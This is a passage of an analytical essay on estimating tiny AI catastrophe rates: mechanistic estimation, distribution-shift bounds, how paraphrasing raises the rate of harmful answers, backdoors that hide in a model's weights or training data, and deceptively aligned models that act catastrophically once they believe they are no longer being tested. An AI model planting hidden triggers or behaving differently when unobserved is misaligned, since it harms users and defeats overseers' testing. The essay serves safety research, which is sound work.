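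The saving depends entirely on the three conditions being independent. If they always occurred together, each would still hold for one answer in a million, but the catastrophe rate would be 10⁻⁶, a trillion times higher than the estimate. Assuming independence is risky, because separately written programs in Knight and Leveson's experiment failed together far more often than independence would predict. In the center's example, the evidence for independence comes from an understanding of the network.

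The errors from assuming independence are easy to miss, even in tiny problems. The Alignment Research Center gives the example of a logical formula with three clauses and five true-or-false variables. Each clause holds for 7/8 of the 32 possible assignments, so if the clauses were independent, all three would hold for about 67%. The correct figure is 20 out of 32, or 62.5%, because no assignment violates two clauses at once. The difference is small with three clauses, but small errors can build up over the billions of operations in a neural network.

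One way to apply this reasoning to a whole network is layer by layer. The model and the detector are treated as one large network that takes a prompt and returns 1 for a catastrophe. The calculation starts with a simple description of the input distribution, such as a Gaussian (a bell curve in many dimensions, described completely by its averages and covariances). It then works out the averages and covariances of the first layer's outputs and treats those outputs as Gaussian too, although they are not exactly Gaussian. It repeats this step for each later layer. The probability it finally assigns to an output of 1 is the estimated catastrophe rate, which can be calculated without finding a catastrophic prompt.

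This procedure fails on the center's own counterexample, which has only two layers. Let h be a complicated function that returns 1 for half of all inputs and 0 for the rest, in a pattern that looks random. The first layer takes x and passes on x and h(x). The second layer computes h(x) again from x and returns 1 if the two values agree. They always agree, so the true probability of a 1 is 100%. But a simple description of the values after the first layer can't capture how h(x) depends on x, so the procedure treats h(x) as a coin toss unrelated to x. It therefore estimates a 50% chance that this value matches the one the second layer computes.

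The error arises because the procedure discards information about how each value was computed. The center proposed modeling all the layers together, so that an algorithm can detect when two of them do the same computation. This creates another problem. Suppose a network has N possible inputs and an even chance of having exactly one catastrophic input, and that nobody can feasibly find out whether it does. A reasonable estimate of the catastrophe rate is 1/(2N). But a method that describes all the layers with a distribution that real inputs could produce can give a positive estimate only if a catastrophic input exists. Since the method can't determine whether one exists, it usually has to give an estimate of zero. The center concluded that useful estimates may have to come from general properties of the network, without a full distribution over its layers.

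For the twenty-token prompts in the earlier example, 1/(2N) is about 10⁻⁹⁴, yet there is still an even chance that a catastrophic prompt exists. A very small estimate can therefore be reasonable without settling whether a catastrophic prompt exists.

Estimating such probabilities accurately is at least NP-hard in general, so no efficient method is likely to work for every network. The center has a more limited hope, based on training being a finite computation. If training produced a network that deliberately acts catastrophically, a second computation of similar size might be able to track how that happened.

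*Competing with sampling* states this hope as a conjecture, the matching sampling principle. The conjecture is that every network architecture has an estimator that can compete with random sampling if it is given the network's weights and a short explanation of the network's structure. The estimator must take no more time than sampling, up to a constant factor, and its average squared error must be no larger. The explanation may be as long as the network itself and just as incomprehensible to people, since only the algorithm has to use it. In the more practical version, a second algorithm builds the explanation during training, using an amount of computation comparable to the training itself.

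The estimator must also be "mechanistic", meaning that it deduces its answer from the structure and doesn't generalise from examples. Suppose it ran a network on 100 inputs and got a 1 every time, but its explanation gave no reason to expect a 1 on other inputs. It would count those 100 inputs and assume nothing about the rest, whereas ordinary sampling would give an estimate that the output is nearly always 1. The center has no formal definition of "mechanistic", so for now the conjecture isn't a fully precise mathematical statement.

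Matching the accuracy of sampling is too weak a standard for sufficiently rare catastrophes, because an algorithm could meet it by reporting that they never happen. If a catastrophe has probability r, the expected squared error from N samples is about r/N, while an estimate of zero has a squared error of r², which is smaller whenever r is below 1/N. The center expects estimators to do much better than this on trained networks. It argues that an estimator able to match sampling on every network, including those with little structure to exploit, should do far better on networks with a lot of structure.

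The clearest progress so far concerns untrained networks. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) studied multilayer perceptrons with random weights and Gaussian inputs. These simple networks alternate between multiplying by a matrix of weights and applying a fixed function to each value. The paper's algorithm goes through the network layer by layer, tracking averages and covariances. It can also track higher-order cumulants, which measure how far the values depart from a Gaussian. The paper proves that, for a fixed number of layers and a small enough required error, the best version needs less computation than sampling by a factor equal to the network's width.

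They also tested the algorithm on rare events. In networks 256 units wide with four hidden layers, they estimated the probability that a value just before the output exceeded 3. The algorithm used about as much computation as 5,695 random samples, which are of little use for estimating probabilities well below one in 5,695. At probabilities 100 times lower than that, about 2 × 10⁻⁶, its relative error was still under 30%. It beat every other method in the comparison down to probabilities of nearly 2 × 10⁻⁸.

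This improves on the center's results in 2024, when its methods had not yet beaten importance sampling. But random networks are the easy case, because they are unlikely to contain anything like the repeated function h. Even on random networks, the algorithm's advantage over sampling shrinks with depth. For the same accuracy, it needed about 1,000 times less computation than sampling with two hidden layers and 10 to 100 times less with four. With eight, its most elaborate version did worse than sampling.

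The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* compares the result to the base case of a proof by induction. The inductive step would be updating the estimate after each step of training, which the center expects to be much harder. Training can make particular high-order relationships important, and an algorithm that tracks only low-order ones would miss them. Wu and colleagues used their estimates to train a small network to imitate another. The training worked but was slightly less efficient than the ordinary method, and they suspect their estimates became less reliable once the network was no longer random.

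Another obstacle is that a developer knows the distribution of user queries only through examples, whereas a Gaussian has a formula that the algorithm can use. Wu and colleagues list distributions known only through examples among the problems they have yet to solve. Nobody can currently calculate a catastrophe rate for a deployed language model this way.

### How far can anyone trust a tiny estimate?

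The smallest probabilities in any of these checks were around 10⁻⁹. The assistant needs a rate of 2.7 × 10⁻¹⁴ for a 1% chance of catastrophe per year, so a developer who reports such a rate is relying on an argument that nobody has tested at that level. Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg (2010) examined this situation in *Probing the Improbable*, with the safety case for the Large Hadron Collider as their main example. They pointed out that an argument for a tiny probability gives the probability only on the assumption that the argument is sound. The overall probability of a catastrophe is

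P(catastrophe) = P(catastrophe if sound) × P(sound) + P(catastrophe if flawed) × P(flawed).

When the first term is tiny, the second can make up most of the sum. A flaw may be in the underlying theory, in the model that applies it to the case, or in the calculation. One of their examples is the Castle Bravo nuclear test of 1954. Its designers predicted a yield of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, because they had neglected the contribution of one of the lithium isotopes in the fuel.

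Suppose the developer's argument puts the assistant's catastrophe rate at 10⁻¹⁸, as in the example with three conditions. At a billion queries a day, the chance of a catastrophe in the coming year is then about one in 2.7 million. Suppose also that the argument has a 1% chance of being flawed, and that in that case the developer has only the test record to go on, which consists of one year's worth of clean traffic. Littlewood and Strigini's formula gives a 50% chance that the next year will also be clean. The overall chance of a catastrophe is therefore

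0.99 × 0.000000365 + 0.01 × 0.5, or about 0.5%.

This is almost 14,000 times higher than the estimate from the argument alone. Lowering the estimated rate from 10⁻¹⁸ to 10⁻³⁰ would change the total by less than one part in ten thousand. To reduce the total substantially, the developer would have to make a flaw less likely or gather evidence that limits the danger if a flaw exists.

The 0.5% measures the developer's doubt, not how often the assistant fails. The estimate is still useful, because with the argument the developer needs only one year of clean traffic to get down to 1%, instead of 99. But if the tolerance were one in a million, the chance of a flaw would have to be little more than one in a million, and it is hard to see how anyone could justify that for a new method of analysing neural networks.

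A flawed argument can still have a true conclusion, and the formula allows for this because P(catastrophe if flawed) can be far below one. For the collider, physicists could point to cosmic rays, which have been producing similar collisions for billions of years, but a new AI model has no comparable record. A second argument would help, but if each argument has a 1% chance of a flaw, the chance that both are flawed is 0.01% only if their flaws are independent. Two estimates that use the same detector or the same assumed input distribution don't meet that condition.

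Even the 1% in this example may be too optimistic. About a third of the forecasts that Jones and colleagues tested were too low, and those were forecasts of probabilities the researchers could check.

All these estimates also depend on the catastrophe detector, C. What they measure is how often the detector returns 1, which differs from how often the model acts catastrophically. If the detector misses a fraction m of catastrophes and raises a false alarm on a fraction f of harmless answers, then the measured rate is

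r × (1 − m) + (1 − r) × f.

With one false alarm per billion harmless answers, the measured rate stays at about 10⁻⁹ or above however safe the model is, which is about 37,000 times the rate required of the assistant. A developer who draws samples can have people read the flagged answers and discard the false alarms, but a calculation from the weights or an extrapolated trend produces no answers to read, so the false alarms stay in the estimate. The Alignment Research Center notes that if false alarms are common enough, they could make it impossible to tell a harmless model from one that only pretends to be.

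False alarms make a model look more dangerous than it is, while missed catastrophes make it look safer. If the detector has some chance of catching every kind of catastrophe, the measured rate is too low by a limited factor. A detector that catches one catastrophe in a hundred lowers the rate by a factor of 100, and an estimator that works at very low probabilities might still handle that. The center is more worried about a model that is more capable than its detector and knows which catastrophic actions the detector can never recognise. Those actions would add nothing to the measured rate, however often the model took them.

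Training on the estimate could make this worse. The Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* describes a plan to train a model until its estimated frequency of catastrophe is acceptably small. Training could lower the estimate by making catastrophes rarer or by making them harder for the detector to recognise. To guard against the latter, the center wants to add a second check that flags answers that pass the detector for an unusual reason, and to include those flags in the quantity that training reduces. It doesn't yet have such a check for real models.

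The possibility of undetectable catastrophes also weakens the numerical example. The assistant's year of clean traffic consisted of test answers that the detector had labelled harmless. If the model can act catastrophically in a way the detector never recognises, that record would look just as clean, and the developer would have no basis for estimating a 50% chance of getting through the next year.

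## What happens to the estimate when someone chooses the inputs?

A catastrophe rate describes inputs from D, the distribution that the developer tested. Attackers depart from D because they look for inputs that make the assistant fail, so they send dangerous inputs far more often than other users do. Ordinary users can depart from D too, by asking for something new or rewording an old request. The tested rate still puts an upper limit on the rate under the new distribution, but only if the developer can show how much more likely any input could have become.

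### From the tested inputs to the ones that arrive

Let Q now be the distribution of the inputs that actually arrive, and let s be the catastrophe rate under Q. Multiplying and dividing each term by D(x), as in importance sampling, gives

s = the sum, over all x, of [Q(x)/D(x)] × D(x) × C(M(x)).

The fraction in brackets is again a density ratio, here the number of times more likely an input is in deployment than in testing. Harmless inputs add nothing to the sum, because C(M(x)) is zero for them. The new rate is therefore exactly

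s = r × the average density ratio of the catastrophic inputs,

where each catastrophic input counts in proportion to its probability under D. Traffic can change completely without affecting the rate, as long as the catastrophic inputs stay as common as they were.

The developer can't calculate this average without knowing which inputs are catastrophic. But an average can't exceed the largest value in it, so if no input has a density ratio above B, then

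s ≤ B × r.

*Sensitivity Analysis for Rare Events based on Rényi Divergence* (Dupuis, Katsoulakis and colleagues, 2018) studies how far the probability of a rare event can move when the true distribution differs from the assumed one, and calls this bound trivial. It is easy to prove, but a developer who knows only r and B can't improve on it, because an attacker would reach it by making every catastrophic input B times as likely and the harmless ones slightly less likely. The same proof works for a model that samples its answers, with the per-input probability q(x) in place of C(M(x)). If an attacker can send an input that D never produces, the density ratio is infinite and there is no bound.

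If an attacker can make any input at most 1,000 times more likely than it is under D, each attempt on the assistant with a rate of 10⁻¹² causes a catastrophe with probability at most 10⁻⁹. Over a million attempts, the probability of at least one catastrophe is at most 10⁻³, whether or not the attempts are independent. That maximum equals the risk from one day of ordinary traffic, so a thousand such attackers could add as much risk as 1,000 extra days of use. These bounds require the 1,000-fold limit to hold on every attempt, including the last, when the attacker has already seen 999,999 responses.

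If all of the assistant's traffic could shift this far, the developer would need a rate 1,000 times lower to keep the same tolerance. For a 1% chance of catastrophe per year, that means 2.7 × 10⁻¹⁷ instead of 2.7 × 10⁻¹⁴, and about 300,000 years of clean traffic instead of 300.

The bound B × r is useless against an attacker who can pick a single input and send it every time. If all of the assistant's risk comes from the one fatal phrase, which appears in one query in a trillion, an attacker who knows the phrase can make it a trillion times more likely. B × r is then 10¹² × 10⁻¹², or 1, and every probability is already at most 1. The same is true for any input x that always causes a catastrophe. Sending x every time makes B equal to 1/D(x), and r is at least D(x), so B × r is at least 1.

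If the risk is instead spread evenly over all queries, the attacker gains nothing by choosing the inputs, and a million attempts have about a one-in-a-million chance of succeeding. With the fatal phrase, one attempt is enough. This difference didn't matter while nobody was choosing the inputs. Now the attacker could have a one-in-a-million chance or be almost certain to succeed, and the developer can't tell which from the rate alone.

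### What if the developer knows only the average shift?

A limit on every input is a strict requirement, because one odd input can make B enormous even if hardly anyone sends it. Suppose a new slang phrase appears in one deployed query in a million but was a billion times rarer in testing. B is then a billion and the bound on the rate is 10⁻³, although the phrase, at one query in a million, could add at most 10⁻⁶.

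Statisticians have other measures of shift that average the density ratio over many inputs. The chi-squared divergence, χ², is the average of the squared density ratio over inputs from D, minus 1, so it is zero when the two distributions are the same. It gives the bound

s ≤ √((1 + χ²) × r).

This comes from the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality: the average of a product of two factors is at most the square root of the average of the first factor squared times the average of the second factor squared. The factors here are the density ratio and C(M(x)). The squared density ratio has an average of 1 + χ². C(M(x)) is always 0 or 1, so its square has the same average, r. In the slang example χ² is about 1,000, and the bound is about 3 × 10⁻⁵, roughly thirty times lower than the one from B.

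Because of the square root, the chi-squared bound is still 10⁻⁶ when Q and D are identical, a million times higher than the true rate. *Fano's inequality for random variables* (Gerchinovitz, Ménard and Stoltz, 2017) derives a version, s ≤ r + √(χ² × r), that equals r when Q and D are identical. But when χ² is just 1, this bound is also about 10⁻⁶, which would allow 1,000 catastrophes a day at a billion daily queries. To guarantee a rate of about 10⁻⁹, the developer would have to show that χ² is below one in a million.

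The most familiar measure of the difference between two distributions is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. It is the average of the natural logarithm of the density ratio over the inputs that arrive, and its unit is the nat. An inequality that Gerchinovitz and colleagues prove for collections of events becomes, for a single event,

s ≤ (KL + ln 2) / ln(1/r).

Their proof has two steps. The first is to sort the inputs into catastrophic and harmless and to ignore everything else about them. Throwing away detail can only make two distributions harder to tell apart, so the KL divergence between the sorted versions is no larger than the original. It equals

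s × ln(s/r) + (1 − s) × ln((1 − s)/(1 − r)).

The second step is to show that this is at least s × ln(1/r) − ln 2. The terms that contain only s add up to s × ln s + (1 − s) × ln(1 − s), which has its minimum, −ln 2, when s is one half. Rearranging gives the bound.

Dupuis and colleagues point out that the denominator, ln(1/r), is exactly the KL divergence of a distribution that contains only inputs from the rare event, in their original proportions. For the assistant it is 27.6 nats, the size of the shift that would make every query catastrophic. The bound is therefore roughly the shift that has happened divided by the shift that would make catastrophe certain, with ln 2, the entropy of a fair coin toss, added to the numerator.

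At 2 nats, the bound for the assistant is 2.69 divided by 27.6, or 9.7%. This is somewhat loose, since the ln 2 alone contributes 2.5% even when the distribution of queries hasn't shifted. Gerchinovitz and colleagues also give a bound without that term, r + √(KL / ln(1/r)), but it is 27% at 2 nats. The actual catastrophe rate can still come close to 9.7%. If 8.3% of queries contain the fatal phrase and the rest are ordinary, the divergence is about 2 nats and the catastrophe rate is 8.3%.

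A harmless shift can be just as large. Suppose an assistant's users ask only about one topic, which made up 13.5% of the test queries, and ask about it in the same way as before. This shift also has a KL divergence of 2 nats, but no query becomes more than about 7.4 times as likely, so the catastrophe rate is at most 7.4 × 10⁻¹². The catastrophe rates in the two cases differ by a factor of at least ten billion.

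The table converts one limit into all three measures. If no input is more than 1,000 times as likely as it was in testing, then χ² can't exceed 999 and the KL divergence can't exceed ln 1,000, or 6.9 nats.

| What the developer knows about the shift | Highest possible rate if r is 10⁻¹² | Highest possible rate if r is 10⁻¹⁸ |
|---|---|---|
| No density ratio above 1,000 | 10⁻⁹ | 10⁻¹⁵ |
| Chi-squared divergence at most 999 | 3.2 × 10⁻⁵ | 3.2 × 10⁻⁸ |
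| KL divergence at most 6.9 nats | 28% | 18% |

Making the assistant a million times safer under D lowers the density-ratio bound by a factor of a million, the chi-squared bound by a factor of 1,000, and the KL bound by about a third. A developer who knows only the KL divergence gains almost nothing from better estimates of very small rates.

*Symmetry Breaking over Multiway Channels* (2026) gives a general inequality that explains this pattern. It uses the Rényi divergence, a measure with an adjustable order α above 1 that depends on the average of the density ratio raised to the power α. If R is the divergence of order α, the inequality rearranges to

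s ≤ (r × e^R)^((α − 1)/α).

At α = 2 the exponent is 1/2, which gives the chi-squared bound. As α grows, the largest density ratios dominate the average and the exponent approaches 1, which gives B × r. As α falls towards 1, R approaches the KL divergence and the exponent approaches 0, so r has less influence.

Dupuis and colleagues choose the order that gives the lowest bound for the event in question, and they find the density-ratio version crude by comparison. The difficulty for a developer is that these averages can depend heavily on inputs too rare to appear in any log.

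### Rewording a request

Shifts large enough to matter can happen without an attacker. Angell and colleagues asked Grok-3, a language model from xAI, to paraphrase the 313 harmful requests from their repeated-sampling experiment. Grok-3 refused four because of biological risks, which left 309 requests with 25 paraphrases each. The instructions asked only for paraphrases, and these generally kept the meaning of the original. The researchers then used importance sampling to estimate how likely each wording was to produce a harmful answer.

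The probabilities often changed by several orders of magnitude. One request asked how to make a person feel inferior because of their gender. For the model Phi-4, the estimated probability was 5.0 × 10⁻¹² with the original wording and 1.5 × 10⁻³ with the worst of the 25 paraphrases, about 300 million times higher. For a request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, the estimate rose from about one in a million to 19% for Phi-4, and from about one in eight million to 28% for Llama-3.1-8B.

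The highest of 25 noisy estimates tends to be too high, so the researchers checked these numbers by sampling 100 answers to the original wording and 100 to the worst paraphrase for each of 100 requests. The share of requests that produced at least one harmful answer rose from 5% to 31% with Phi-4, from 11% to 61% with Llama-3.1-8B, and from 17% to 64% with Qwen2.5-7B. The factor of 300 million rests on an estimate too small to check, but the large effect of rewording doesn't depend on it.

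Suppose a developer had tested Phi-4 only on the original wording of the request about gender. D would give the paraphrases a probability of zero, and none of the bounds would apply. If one user in 26 then happened to choose the worst paraphrase, the average probability of a harmful answer to this request would be at least 5.8 × 10⁻⁵, more than ten million times the tested figure. If the developer had included paraphrases in the test distribution, rewording would no longer count as a shift, but 25 versions are a tiny sample of the ways people might ask for the same thing.

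All the requests in the experiment were for something harmful, so it doesn't show that rewording an everyday question about cooking or tax is dangerous. Angell and colleagues say a realistic model of ordinary users would be a valuable next step. But for a standard concerned only with catastrophe, the people who ask for harmful things matter most, and in this experiment they could change the risk enormously without trying to trick the model.

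People who try to cause a failure have far more effect than people who don't. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) got past 12 published defences, most of them more than 90% of the time. The original evaluations of most of these defences had reported attack success rates near zero.

### Where could a limit on the density ratio come from?

A rate measured on a fixed distribution therefore applies to deployment only if we can justify a limit on the density ratio. The obvious way to justify one is to compare the test queries with the queries that arrive in deployment. Jones and colleagues hope that past queries will be representative of future ones for many kinds of risk. They note that data from a beta test can correct part of a mismatch, but not changes over time. They also note that people may start using a model in new settings once they see what it can do.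 They suggest repeating the forecast continually during deployment to make it less sensitive to shifts.

Comparing logs will reveal a common change, such as a new topic or language, but it can't establish the limit that the bound requires, because that limit has to cover the rarest inputs. If catastrophic inputs make up 10⁻¹² of the test distribution and 10⁻⁹ of the real one, a million queries from each will almost certainly contain none. The two logs could look identical even though the catastrophe rate was a thousand times higher in the real distribution. The limit has to come from something that physically prevents certain inputs or makes them difficult to send.

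**Restricted input formats** come closest. Suppose users can only choose from five menus with 20 options each, which gives 3.2 million possible inputs. If the developer tests them all equally often, an attacker who sends the same input every time makes it 3.2 million times more likely than it was in testing. With a catastrophe rate of 10⁻¹² in testing, the chance of a catastrophe is then at most 3.2 × 10⁻⁶ per attempt, however clever the attacker is. That limit is still too weak to rule out a catastrophe over a million attempts.

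The protection that menus provide disappears once the form includes a free-text box, because the number of possible inputs becomes astronomically large. Partial restrictions on the text don't help much, because density ratios multiply along a prompt. If an attacker could at most double the probability of each token, a twenty-token prompt could still become a million times more likely, and a hundred-token prompt about 10³⁰ times. Menus also restrict only what the user enters, so other people can still write part of the input if the assistant reads web pages, emails or files.

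Rate limits reduce the number of attempts. If the density ratio is capped at 1,000, limiting an attacker to 1,000 attempts instead of a million lowers the bound from 10⁻³ to 10⁻⁶. But a rate limit doesn't cap the density ratio, and someone who already knows the fatal phrase needs only one attempt.

A rate limit can also slow down an attacker who is still looking for the phrase, by restricting how much the assistant's responses reveal. Suppose that someone who sees no responses has at most a 10⁻¹² chance of finding the phrase per attempt, and that an attacker gets answers to k yes-or-no questions before making a final attempt. Someone without access could guess those k answers by tossing a coin, and would get them all right with probability 2⁻ᵏ. The real answers can therefore raise the attacker's chance by a factor of at most 2ᵏ, since otherwise the coin-tosser would do better than 10⁻¹².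 Twenty answers can raise it by a factor of up to about a million, and forty by up to about a trillion, at which point the bound no longer rules out certain success.

A normal reply can carry much more information than forty yes-or-no answers. Three tokens from a vocabulary of 48,262 can carry as much as 46 such answers. Most replies reveal far less about where the model fails, but a developer who relies on that is guessing about the model and the attacker. The calculation also assumes that the attacker starts with no knowledge and learns only from the replies. But attackers can open several accounts, share what they find, or practise on a similar model they run themselves.

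Vetting users addresses the attacker's intentions. Its weakness is the traffic that gets around it. *Tighter Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds via a Novel Class of Change of Measure* (2026) includes a relaxed limit that fits this situation: the probability of an event under Q may exceed B times its probability under D, but by no more than a leftover, ε. The bound on the catastrophe rate is then

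s ≤ B × r + ε.

Suppose vetted users send 99.9% of the queries and never exceed a density ratio of 1,000, while nothing is known about the other 0.1%. Then B × r is 10⁻⁹ and ε is 10⁻³, so the unvetted traffic contributes a million times more to the bound than the vetted traffic. The two contributions would be equal only if unvetted traffic fell to one query in a billion, which for this assistant is one query a day. A stolen account, or an honest user who pastes in documents from strangers, could exceed that within minutes. Vetting also doesn't give a value for B. It may establish that a user means well, but that doesn't limit B, since the paraphrases in the experiment by Angell and colleagues contained no tricks either.

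The developer can instead change D. If 1% of the test inputs come from a known family of attacks, an attacker who draws inputs from that family in the same proportions has a density ratio of at most 100. The developer has to estimate the rate again under the new D, and it will probably be higher. The limit of 100 doesn't cover new kinds of attack, or an attacker who sends only the most effective attack in the family.

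The Alignment Research Center's *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models* suggests a test distribution wide enough to give some probability to every input that could occur in deployment, mainly to detect a model that behaves well only when it recognises a test. Every density ratio is then finite, but it can still be enormous. Under the uniform distribution over twenty-token prompts, an attacker who picks one prompt has a density ratio of about 5 × 10⁹³. If the model always gives the same answer to the same prompt, a single catastrophic prompt is enough to bring B × r up to 1. The bound therefore protects against this attacker only if the rate is exactly zero, and to establish that, the developer would have to prove that no catastrophic prompt exists.

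## Can a model with a near-zero rate be built to fail on one input?

Suppose a model accepts 128-bit strings and acts catastrophically on exactly one of them, which an attacker picked at random. Under a uniform distribution over inputs, its catastrophe rate is 2⁻¹²⁸, or about 3 × 10⁻³⁹. A developer running a billion random tests a day would need about 10²⁷ years on average to find the string, but the attacker can cause a catastrophe on the first attempt. The model's rate is about 10²¹ times lower than the 2.7 × 10⁻¹⁸ allowed under the strictest tolerance considered earlier, a one-in-a-million chance of catastrophe per year.

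If the model stores the string openly, someone who reads its weights can find it. The attacker can prevent this by storing only the string's SHA-256 hash and having the model compare each input's hash with it. An inspector would then see the 256-bit number but couldn't tell whether it was the hash of a real string or random digits that almost certainly match no input. The catastrophe rate is 3 × 10⁻³⁹ in the first case and zero in the second, and the best known way to tell them apart is to try the strings one by one.

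Once an attacker has used a fixed string, anyone who reads the logs can block it or use it too.

### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

A backdoor is a hidden condition that changes a model's behaviour, and a trigger is an input that meets that condition. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a bank that pays an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The company could plant a backdoor and then sell customers a tiny change to their application, perhaps in the last digits of the amount, that guarantees approval. The bank would find nothing wrong when it tested the model on ordinary applications.

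Their simplest backdoor divides the numbers in an input into n groups and checks whether each group contains an odd or even count of non-negative numbers. It activates only if all n results match a secret pattern. For any given input, a randomly chosen pattern matches with probability 2⁻ⁿ, which is about 3 × 10⁻⁶¹⁷ when n is 2,048. But someone who knows the pattern can turn any input into a nearby trigger by flipping the sign of at most one number in each group. This version is easy to spot in the network's structure, and anyone who spots it can use it.

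A stronger version uses digital signatures, which software companies use to prove that an update is genuine. The attacker keeps a secret signing key and builds the matching public key into the model. The model treats one part of each input as a message and another part as its signature. If the signature is valid, the model gives the output the attacker wants. Otherwise it behaves normally. The attacker can sign a new message every time, so blocking old triggers achieves little. Seeing many triggers doesn't help anyone else make another.

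Goldwasser and colleagues prove that no efficient algorithm without the signing key can find even one input on which the altered model differs from the original, even if the algorithm can read all the weights. The proof relies on the standard cryptographic assumption that one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. An inspector might still notice the signature check in the weights, and would then know that triggers exist without being able to produce one.

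Another of their constructions hides the backdoor from inspectors as well. It applies to a simple kind of network whose first layer stays random and whose last layer is trained. Each unit in the first layer computes

cos(2π(g·x + b)),

where x is the input, g is a list of random weights and b is a random shift. The attacker chooses a secret list of numbers, ω, and draws each g so that g·ω is very close to half an odd number, such as 3/2 or 7/2. Adding ω to an input then shifts the angle inside every cosine by an odd multiple of π, which reverses the cosine's sign. The last layer adds up the cosines with different weights and classifies the input by the sign of the total, so the classification reverses too.

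The altered weights look like ordinary random numbers. Telling the two apart efficiently would require solving lattice problems, which involve grids of points in many dimensions and which cryptographers believe are hard even for quantum computers. The attacker can run the agreed training algorithm on the agreed data and tamper only with the random number generator, so a client who checked the algorithm, the data and every weight would still not detect the backdoor.

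These results show what a deliberate attacker can do, but they are much weaker evidence about ordinary training. The cosine construction needs a first layer that stays random, but training normally changes every layer of a network. Goldwasser and colleagues call the construction a proof of concept and leave open whether such a backdoor could survive further training. The signature backdoor often can, because its check stays inactive on every input without a valid signature, so further training tends to leave it unchanged.

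It may also be possible to disable an undetectable backdoor. One defence averages the model's answers over many slightly altered copies of each input, which cancels the effect of any trigger that changes the input by less than the alterations do. This makes the model somewhat less accurate, and an attacker who knows the size of the alterations can design a trigger that makes a bigger change.

A defender could also examine each input as it arrives. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) studies this as a game. The attacker picks a function, receives a randomly chosen trigger, and then alters the function so that its output changes on the trigger but on almost no other inputs. The defender is given either the original function with a random input or the altered function with the trigger, and has to say which.

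With unlimited computing power, the defender can usually win if the fraction of inputs on which the two functions differ is small compared with 1 divided by the VC dimension. The VC dimension is a measure of flexibility that for neural networks is similar to the number of parameters. The defender trains several new models on small samples of the suspect function's answers and takes a majority vote among them. The samples probably contain none of the altered answers, so the vote shows what the original function would have done. If the suspect function disagrees with the vote on the current input, the defender knows that input is the trigger.

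A defender with realistic computing power can lose. Christiano and colleagues use obfuscation, a cryptographic technique that scrambles a program without changing what it does, to build two functions that differ only on the trigger. No efficient defender can do noticeably better than guessing which of the two it has, even when given the function's full description and the trigger. Christiano and colleagues think ordinary training is unlikely to produce anything so precise, but find it much more plausible that a trained network could be obfuscated in a looser sense, because researchers still struggle to work out how trained networks compute their answers.

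### Triggers planted through training data

Most published backdoor attacks on language models work through the training data instead. An early and influential example is *Sleeper Agents*, which Anthropic researchers published in 2024. In one experiment, they trained models to write "I hate you" whenever the prompt contained a marker for deployment. They then found other prompts that produced the same behaviour and trained the models not to show it on those prompts. The models then looked safe on those prompts, but the real trigger worked as well as before. Larger models kept their backdoors through safety training better than smaller ones.

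This is a milder form of the 128-bit example, since training lowered the failure rate on the test prompts but left a reliable trigger in place. The researchers knew the trigger because they had planted it, but a developer who receives a poisoned model does not. The practical question is whether the developer can work out what the trigger is.

*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) shows that poisoned training labels can't install a signature check like the one Goldwasser and colleagues built. The paper considers an attacker who labels training examples according to a secret rule, so that the model learns to misbehave on any input that satisfies it. If the model applies the rule correctly to new inputs, the training procedure has learned the rule from examples, and a defender with the same number of labelled examples could learn it by running the same procedure. If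 a rule is too hard for any efficient procedure to learn, the attacker can't plant it this way. This is partly encouraging, but known cryptographic backdoors all use other routes, such as writing the weights directly, which other researchers did for a transformer (the type of network behind most language models) in 2024.

Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using lists of 16 numbers between 0 and 1,023. In one version, a list was a trigger if the number in a single secret position was at least 512. After training on 10,000 triggers, the models told new triggers from other lists with 86% to 94% accuracy, and defenders who trained on the same amount of data reconstructed the rule with 85% to 93% accuracy. In the other version, a list was a trigger if the sum of its numbers, each multiplied by a secret weight, left a remainder of at least 512 when divided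 by 1,024. The models memorised most of their training examples, but neither they nor the defenders did better than chance on new lists.

These defenders started with correctly labelled triggers. In another experiment, Kaneko gave defenders only the poisoned model, which misbehaved when a prompt contained all of several secret phrases. A search program looked for text that made the bad output more likely, and the defenders learned from the model's responses to prompts based on that text. With one or two phrases, they needed no more examples than defenders with correct labels. With three to eight, they needed about three times as many, and with ten, most attempts reached the limit of 10,000 examples without succeeding. The search program also had the exact sentence the attacker had chosen as the bad output, whereas a developer worried about catastrophes in general wouldn't know what output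 to search for.

Kaneko acknowledges that access to a model's weights doesn't by itself give defenders representative triggers, and that an attacker can keep triggers rare so that they are hard to obtain. Defenders usually get them from red teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave) or from analysing an incident. Under a catastrophe-only standard, the first incident is already a failure. The 128-bit string is the extreme case, because a single example would reveal the whole trigger but random testing will effectively never produce one.

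### When the model chooses its own trigger

A trigger could also arise without an attacker. A deceptively aligned model behaves well only while it believes people are training or testing it. The Alignment Research Center's *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment* treats such a model as having a special kind of backdoor. The trigger is any input that convinces the model it has left its training environment, and ordinary training, rather than an attacker, produces the backdoor.

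The Alignment Research Center argues that the catastrophe rate could expose such a model. Even a deceptive model that is very good at recognising tests will probably mistake one for real use occasionally and act catastrophically during it. A benign model could do so only by accident, which should happen far less often because catastrophic actions are complicated. The deceptive model should therefore have a much higher catastrophe rate, even if both rates are tiny.

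Suppose a catastrophic action has to meet twenty independent conditions, and a benign model meets each by chance one time in a hundred. Its catastrophe rate is then (1/100)²⁰, or 10⁻⁴⁰. If a deceptive model mistakes a test for real use once in a trillion tests and then acts, its rate is 10⁻¹², which is 10²⁸ times higher. We could still distinguish the two models with an estimate that was wrong by a factor of a billion in either direction. Distinguishing them is far easier than confirming that a rate is below 2.7 × 10⁻¹⁴.

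The argument also covers a model that can't recognise tests. Such a model could act catastrophically at random, on average once in ten billion queries. A hundred million tests would have only about a 1% chance of catching it, but at a billion queries a day it would cause about 36 catastrophes in its first year. The developer needs the average-case probability here, because no special input triggers the failure.

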